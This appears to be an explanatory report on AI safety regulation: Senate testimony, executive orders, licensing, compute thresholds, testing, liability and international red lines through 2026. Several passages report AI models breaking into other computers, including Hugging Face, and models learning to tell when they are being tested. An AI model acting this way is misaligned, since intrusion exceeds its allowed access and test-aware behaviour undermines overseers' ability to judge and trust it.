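- pay for research on how to test models, since without good measurements the rules would be "a rubber stamp"

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, but he wanted them in place by 2025 or 2026. He later said that Anthropic had put disclosure first in these years, but he was already asking for tests that could keep a model off the market.

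Bengio asked for licences, legal liability and independent audits, and wanted the world to spend at least as much on AI safety as on making AI more capable. He guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. He also wanted research on defences against rogue AI, because some people would break any rule. He proposed that non-profit laboratories in several allied countries do this work, so that no single government would control a superhuman AI if that country's democracy failed.

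Stuart Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international one. In Russell (2023), *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he described his field as the problem of keeping power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and for a kill switch that operators must use if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers. OpenAI's models broke into other computers in 2026.

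Russell's most distinctive request was for compulsory recalls. If a system did something forbidden, such as defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, its developer would have to withdraw it from the market until the developer could show that it would never do so again. Russell estimated that investors were putting $10 billion a month into companies pursuing human-level AI, far more than any agency could spend on safety. The threat of a recall would give those companies a reason to spend their own money on understanding their systems. Developers had no known way to give such a guarantee for a large language model, which Russell thought was "no excuse", so a strict recall rule might have kept most chatbots off the market.

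Amodei also wanted the government to be able to recall AI systems, but as a backup for when tests failed. He expected safety to come from better measurement, as it did with aircraft, while Russell preferred designs with mathematical guarantees. They also differed on China. Amodei wanted export and security measures that would give America "breathing room" to regulate itself. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month earlier, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from what were mostly "copycat systems". Bengio wanted to agree with China on basic safety rules.

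All three worried about companies publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Bengio suggested that governments stop further releases of the largest models. Amodei thought the models already available posed fairly limited risks, but that the trend was dangerous because a developer cannot correct or withdraw a model once other people have copies.

### Schumer's closed forums

In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would register and license the most powerful AI products. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, supported licences for advanced models and an independent agency at their hearing on 12 September, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

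The next day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, opened a rival process. He thought ordinary hearings, where senators take turns asking about unrelated subjects, would not produce good policy. Between September and December he held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the press and the public. Altman, Musk, Gates and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, a much easier question than Kennedy's, all the guests raised their hands. Hawley stayed away and objected to giving the largest technology companies a private audience.

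In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a "roadmap" based on the forums. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year in government money on non-defence AI research and development, and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees. It did not propose a licensing agency. Neither the roadmap nor the Blumenthal–Hawley outline led Congress to pass a general law on AI safety.

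### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House moved faster by asking companies for promises. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking
- share information about risks with governments and each other
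- protect unreleased models from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images
- publish each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses
- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as disease and climate change

Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies said they would keep the promises until similar regulations came into force. Eight more companies, including IBM, joined in September.

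Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", using safety testing as an example. Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months, while he understood that another company had given the same job to graduate students. Both could say they had kept the promise. None of the companies promised to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

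### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made some of these requests legal requirements. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a sufficiently large model had to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and size.

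The order used compute thresholds, which Altman had called the easiest method but not the best. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the main threshold in 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about twelve days, but real runs would take longer because clusters never reach their theoretical maximum. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below the threshold, so the duty applied mainly to future models, as Altman had wanted for licences.

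The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. Other provisions covered screening orders for synthetic DNA, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting workers and civil rights. The table compares the witnesses' main requests with the two measures.

| Request | Who made it | Voluntary commitments | Executive Order 14110 |
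|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell, Smith | No | No |
| New regulatory agency | Altman, Marcus, Russell, Smith | No | No, it used existing departments |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Altman, Marcus, Amodei | Tests, but no pass mark | Duty to report results, but no pass mark |
| Independent audits | Altman, Amodei, Bengio | Some outside testing | Not required |
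| Power to recall products | Marcus, Amodei, Russell | No | No |
| Legal liability | Montgomery, Bengio | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Russell | Yes, for sound and images | Guidance |
| Better methods of testing | Marcus, Amodei | Company research | NIST guidelines |
| Protection of models from theft | Amodei | Yes | Duty to report measures taken |

The government mainly gained information. A company whose model failed every test had to report the failure but could still release the model. Biden could not do much more alone, since a general licensing system with its own agency would have needed a law and a budget from Congress. By May 2025, Altman no longer wanted such a system. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 testimony with his return to the Senate that month, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

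### Revocation, and a new name for the safety institute

Any later president could revoke Biden's executive order. House Republicans were already hostile to it by March 2024, judging by the title of a House Oversight Committee hearing that month, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few days later he signed his own order, directing officials to identify policies made under Biden's that might hold back American AI and to suspend or rescind them. The revocation did not cancel the companies' voluntary commitments, which did not depend on Biden's order.

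The US AI Safety Institute survived in a different form. The Biden administration had set it up within NIST in November 2023 to develop tests for advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and it later tested models from both companies with its British counterpart. This was the closest the government came to the testing Amodei had requested, but the institute could not block a release or compel a company to take part.

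In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models by voluntary agreement, but would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking for compulsory testing, three years after he first asked the Senate for it.

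## Which rules have researchers proposed, and how would they work?

Most witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearings named the rules they wanted in a sentence or two. Two papers from the same year explained in more detail how such rules could work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described licences, safety standards and the powers a regulator would need. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) proposed stricter rules and far more money for safety research. This consensus paper came out before the British AI summit, and the journal Science published it in May 2024.

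Both papers focus on the developers of the most capable models rather than their users. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly during training, and that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is on sale. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023, users posted copies online within about a week, against Meta's terms. A rule that applies only when someone uses a model in a risky way may therefore take effect too late.

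### Licences to train and release models

Anderljung and colleagues described two kinds of licence. For a deployment licence, a developer would have to show a regulator that its model met set safety standards before releasing it widely. This is much like the drug-style review that Marcus had proposed to the Senate. A developer would need a development licence before training the model. To get one, it might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the dangers of the planned training run.

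The case for the earlier licence is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company may use a model internally for months or never sell it. The US already regulates some other research at this stage. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

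The regulator would need powers to demand information, visit sites and order audits. If a developer broke the rules, the regulator could publish its name, fine it or withdraw its licence. A government could also create a regulator that has most of these powers but doesn't issue licences. It would punish breaches afterwards instead of checking in advance.

Bengio and Hinton's group wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They suggested rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain milestones. If progress was slow, the strict rules would never apply, so people who disagreed about the future of AI could still agree on the law.

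Anderljung's group thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. They also worried that licences would concentrate power in the few companies that held them, that a government could abuse its control, and that developers might move abroad. To prevent such moves, they suggested applying the rules to any model offered to a country's residents, wherever its developer was based. They proposed subsidies to help small firms with the cost of compliance, but these would not shorten the wait for a licence, which is a problem for a start-up with only a few months of money left.

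Licensing would be hardest on openly released models, because the same proposal would require developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release a public good in general, but compared withholding a dangerous model to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because software flaws can usually be fixed, but nobody may ever find a way to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

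### Compute thresholds and a worked example

Under a compute threshold, a developer estimates how much computation a planned training run will take and, if the total is above the threshold, notifies the regulator and takes on further duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favoured this method because a developer can make the estimate before training, a company that rents out chips can check it, and most small developers fall below the threshold. But they saw it only as a first filter, after which safeguards should be chosen based on tests of the model itself.

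The computation used in training is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

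6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so the developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It is below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> used in both Biden's revoked order and California's law.

Both thresholds become less effective as training algorithms improve. Bengio and Hinton's group estimated that the algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. The model trained after two years would be as capable and dangerous as the example, but it would fall below the European threshold.

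Meanwhile, more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost around $100 million or more. Bengio and Hinton's group wrote that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, which would lower that cost to about $36 million by 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Anderljung's group suggested a threshold that falls automatically as algorithms improve. This would cover newcomers that need less compute, but it would also bring in even more companies.

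The European and American lines also ignore computation used after training, when a model can give better answers by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that uses these methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. The example model would then perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 7.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the American line, but its official total would hardly change.

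Lawmakers could also try to count the computation a model uses after training, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody used it. The paper also notes that extra computation has limits, and that a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more.

A single compute threshold also suits specialised models badly. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), developers trained the biology model ESM3 with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European threshold, though the Commission could still choose to regulate it on other grounds. Biden's separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained on biological data would have covered a model of that size.

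Where to set the compute threshold is now a political dispute. In October 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that set it at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks is right that 10<sup>25</sup> no longer marks the frontier. But if lawmakers raised the threshold to 10<sup>27</sup>, a developer could match today's leading models a year later and stay below it.

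### Risk assessment and outside testing

Under the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a developer would test a model during training and again immediately afterwards. Some tests would look for dangerous capabilities, such as designing a chemical weapon or persuading a person to commit a crime. Others would examine whether the model reliably does what its developer intends and whether it can deceive its testers. Outside experts would then check the work, with enough time and access to find problems that the company had missed. The results would determine how the developer could release the model:

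| Result | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Monitor it closely, perhaps for a year, and keep copies from high-risk parties |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which germs would evade them | Check customers' identities, forbid some uses and monitor the rest |
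| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic germ and order its manufacture | Keep it off the market, guard it and consider deleting it |

After release, the developer would run a shorter assessment every few months and before any large update, because users often find abilities that testers missed.

Bengio and Hinton's group wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans keep risk within limits set by the government. Aircraft and medical device makers already do this. Auditors would work on site from the start of development and could examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. The group thought this was necessary because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one.

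Later evidence supports their caution about tests. Countries at the British summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. It reviews the science without recommending particular policies. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in real use. Fattahi's (2026) summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that models are learning to tell when they are being tested. A good result is weaker evidence if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

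The 2026 report also describes an "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarises. Governments may hold back useful technology if they act early on little evidence, but may act too late if they wait for good evidence.

Even a perfect test would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes comparing companies by expected harm, with separate estimates for the harm that would happen anyway and the harm that AI adds. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. It would add 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. For an attack that has never happened, however, these probabilities are mostly guesses by experts.

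Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own outside evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to a Politico report described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But if companies also choose their evaluators, strict evaluators may get less work.

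### Incident reports

Both papers from 2023 propose requiring companies to report serious accidents to the regulator. The regulator could then investigate, and the developer might have to reassess its model and tighten the safeguards. Companies that didn't report an accident would be fined. Both papers also propose legal protection for whistleblowers, because a company can't be fined until someone discovers the unreported accident. Because the reports could help an attacker, Anderljung's group would let only a few officials see the sensitive parts.

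Reporting costs a small firm little, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which models will be dangerous. It works less well for openly released models, since their developers may never learn what other people do with the copies. A reporting law can also miss important events. California, New York and Illinois all have incident-reporting rules (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but California's law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

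### Liability for harm

Liability rules are enforced by the people an AI system harms, who can sue the developer. The developer pays if a court finds that it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. Bengio and Hinton's group asked regulators to clarify how existing law applies to frontier AI. They wanted the law to cover harm that foreseeably follows from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict, so that a company could not excuse itself by saying its model behaved unexpectedly. They would also hold a developer liable if the claims in its safety case proved false, which would discourage exaggeration.

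A start-up with a harmless product would pay little under such a rule, and the government would not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But liability is weakest against the worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anderljung's group wanted advance rules for the models whose harms would be too serious to remedy afterwards.

Open models make it harder to assign blame. If a criminal downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, a court has to decide how much of the damage the developer should have foreseen. A developer that expects to pay for harm caused by strangers' changes may stop publishing its models. Liability rules are also hard to pass. California's legislators gave up liability provisions to pass their AI safety bill, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

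### A third of research budgets for safety

Bengio and Hinton's group called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The money would pay for research on making models honest and reliable in new situations, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse. The group did not set a deadline for this spending or propose inspections or penalties to enforce it.

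A law would need all of these and a definition of safety research. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell, so a company could meet much of its quota by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure the computing part of the budget. Each company would log the chip-hours behind every job, separate research that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals. They admit that a company could cheat the basic version, but think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. They designed the method for slowing AI development, but it could also help to check a safety quota for computing time, though not for researchers' salaries.

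*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies give a quarter of their computing power to safety once models score 205 on an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. This trigger avoids arguments about dates but would give companies a reason to argue about the index.

### Why the economists' statement stays general

Few of these rules would help workers who lose their jobs to a safe, licensed model. In July 2026 more than 200 people signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement about such losses. The economist Anton Korinek, who had also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of its four organisers. More than half of the signers were economists, and over a dozen had won Nobel prizes, according to *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026). The signers warned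 that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They asked policymakers for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards benefiting humanity, but did not propose specific taxes, benefits or laws.

Like the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, this statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures if it had been more detailed. The law firm CMS points out in *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) that experts still disagree about how large and how fast the disruption will be, and the statement itself calls for more research on the economics of AI. An economist who expects mass unemployment and one who expects a modest adjustment can both support preparation, but they would probably design very different benefits.

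### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that governments should mostly strengthen society's defences instead of trying to keep powerful models from people who would misuse them. They call this approach resilience in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so a spam filter is often a better place to stop the fraud. They also argue that restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, concentrate power in a few companies, and fail badly if even one dangerous model leaks. They do support transparency rules, which help defenders anticipate threats.

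The compute example supports their point about cost. If the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, restricting its developer only delays others from building an equivalent. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They wrote that if millions of people could afford to build a frontier model, governments might do better to regulate how people use such models and to protect against dangerous uses. They already wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The 2026 safety report, whose authors include both Kapoor and Narayanan, also calls for resilience, alongside several layers of safeguards on the models themselves.

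The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether defences can keep up with AI. Bengio and Hinton's group expected AI systems to become able to get around any defence people build, so defenders would eventually need safe AI of their own. Resilience probably works best against frequent, survivable harms such as email fraud, because defenders can learn from each attack. They might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Vaccines and DNA screening also take years to put in place, so people who favour resilience have some reason to want the delay that restrictions would provide.

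## What international agreements have been called for?

Rules in one country do little about a dangerous model built in another, so some researchers want states to agree on limits. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a short list of things no AI system should do. By October 2025, a much broader coalition was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits and set up a UN scientific panel. In September 2026, the US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but no treaty yet limits what frontier AI companies may build.

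### Red lines from Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio and Russell attended the first, near Oxford in October 2023, with Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group asked governments to make developers register their most capable models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Bengio as wanting developers to demonstrate safety before they train a system. Russell added that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems."

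The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
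- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines

Several of these lines forbid an ability, so a model that could copy itself would violate them even if it never did so. This standard is strict, given the limits of testing. Enforcing the other lines depends on the one on deception, because a regulator can't enforce any of them against a model that hides what it can do. The lines also need sharper definitions. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, governments could have argued for months over whether the harm was "serious".

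On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their list to senior Chinese officials and to executives such as Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the officials as enthusiastic, though FAR.AI helped run the dialogues. Two months later, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, asked governments at the Seoul AI summit to broker a consensus on red lines. He argued that they should take precautions because nobody could predict how general-purpose AI would develop.

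In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for each country to have an AI safety authority, and for these authorities to sign emergency preparedness agreements with one another. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the authorities would commit to registering models and requiring disclosures from developers. A developer would have to show its own country's authority that a system would not cross the red lines. The statement reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that states could keep products off their markets if the developer had ignored the global standards. The scientists also asked for research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims without learning its commercial or military secrets.

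A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on misalignment. These dialogues are good evidence that fear of losing control of AI extends beyond California and London, but weaker evidence of how common it is among Chinese scientists, because the same people kept attending. Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

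### A deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took up the scientists' idea and publicly demanded binding red lines by 2026. Three nonprofit and academic groups launched it on 22 September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The signers included former heads of state, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* also lists Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance supported the call as well.

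The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They left the choice of lines to governments, though their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. This made the call easier to sign than the Beijing list, because people worried about mass surveillance and people worried about engineered viruses could both support it while hoping for different treaties. The call was much firmer about the form of the agreement, and a declaration of shared concern would not meet its demands, however many countries signed.

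The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also proposed building on companies' existing promises, so that the same thresholds would apply to every advanced developer. Fifteen months was a conceivable timeline for such an agreement. Governments negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in about nine months. But they had already signed a framework treaty, and the largest manufacturer of the chemicals had come to support limits.

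Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council debated AI. Bengio briefed the members, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, renewed his own call for a binding treaty by 2026. That treaty would ban weapons that kill without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the US rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

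### Why royalty signed a ban and company heads did not

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, went further than any list of red lines. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

More than 71,000 people have signed the open letter calling for a ban on AI superintelligence. Among the best known are Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser and disagrees with Bannon on most issues, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The Center for AI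 Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and counted five Nobel laureates among them.

The statement attracted such varied signers partly because its preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to national security and extinction, so a friar and a populist strategist could each find a reason to sign. The institute also presented the ban as compatible with useful AI tools, so supporters did not have to oppose advances in medicine. And most signers had nothing to lose, because the cost of a ban would fall on a handful of companies.

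The preamble notes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who head such companies, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but not this one, which would have required them to tell their investors and staff that their company's main goal should be illegal. Some of them also believe that if superintelligence is coming anyway, a careful developer should build it before a careless one does.

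The two conditions for lifting the ban are vague. LeCun and Hinton have studied the same technology for decades and still disagree about whether it is dangerous, so the ban might last forever if "broad scientific consensus" is read strictly, though a sympathetic panel of experts might lift it in a year if the phrase is read loosely. It is also unclear which countries' publics have to agree, since a superintelligence built in America would affect people in India, who have no vote in American elections. Lawmakers would also have to find something measurable to prohibit, such as training runs above a compute threshold.

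### The pope, Altman and the Manchester Compact

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, were missing, according to Catholic World News. By then there were many declarations of principle, but no international body had the power to enforce any of them on an AI company.

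On 23 September 2026, Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). His requests were milder than that statement suggests, since they didn't include the kind of inspections he had supported in 2023, when he and two colleagues proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Amodei, who spoke by video, also called for global cooperation on standards. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

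The most developed plan by a head of government comes from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He told the General Assembly that week that Britain could be an "honest broker" between the powers. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* noted that he was speaking only hours after Trump had promised to resist such efforts. On 30 November Burnham gave his plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails", which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

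- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree to a pact based on human control of AI while Britain chairs the group in 2027. The summit is in Manchester that November (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his announcement. Hassabis then publicly endorsed the call for a pact (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

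The guardrail on independent checks could become an enforceable rule, because a government can verify whether a company gave the experts access. The guardrail on control sets a goal that nobody knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the G20 took this guardrail literally, it would have to forbid systems that developers can't show they control, which Burnham has not proposed. The institute is to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

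He hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on a Politico analysis, Brown was the last British leader to chair the G20 and used it to strengthen financial regulation. But the banks had already failed by then, and the American government wanted a deal.

### What governments agreed instead

| Date | Outcome | Who joined | Content |
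|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Recognition that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 governments and the EU, but not China | A promise to identify levels of unacceptable risk |
| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Each company sets risk thresholds and holds back models that exceed them |
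| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| August 2025 | UN resolution | The General Assembly | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| February 2026 | Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | The US and China | Contact about AI incidents, and talks on risks and benefits |

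Governments came closest to agreeing on red lines in Seoul. They agreed to jointly set thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but no shared thresholds appeared there. Meanwhile, companies had promised to set their own thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides which risks are intolerable and judges whether its model exceeds its thresholds, and no government can punish it for getting this wrong.

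The subject changed in Paris, where the statement was mostly about access, sustainability and inclusion. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates against excessive regulation and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States refused to sign the statement. Britain also refused, but complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. A year later, the United States and China both signed the Delhi declaration because it was voluntary and general.

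The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who review evidence but cannot make rules. The US voted against appointing them in February 2026. The panel's companion at the UN, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets every country discuss AI, which the summits did not, but cannot bind them. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty protects human rights and democracy but sets no absolute limits on frontier models.

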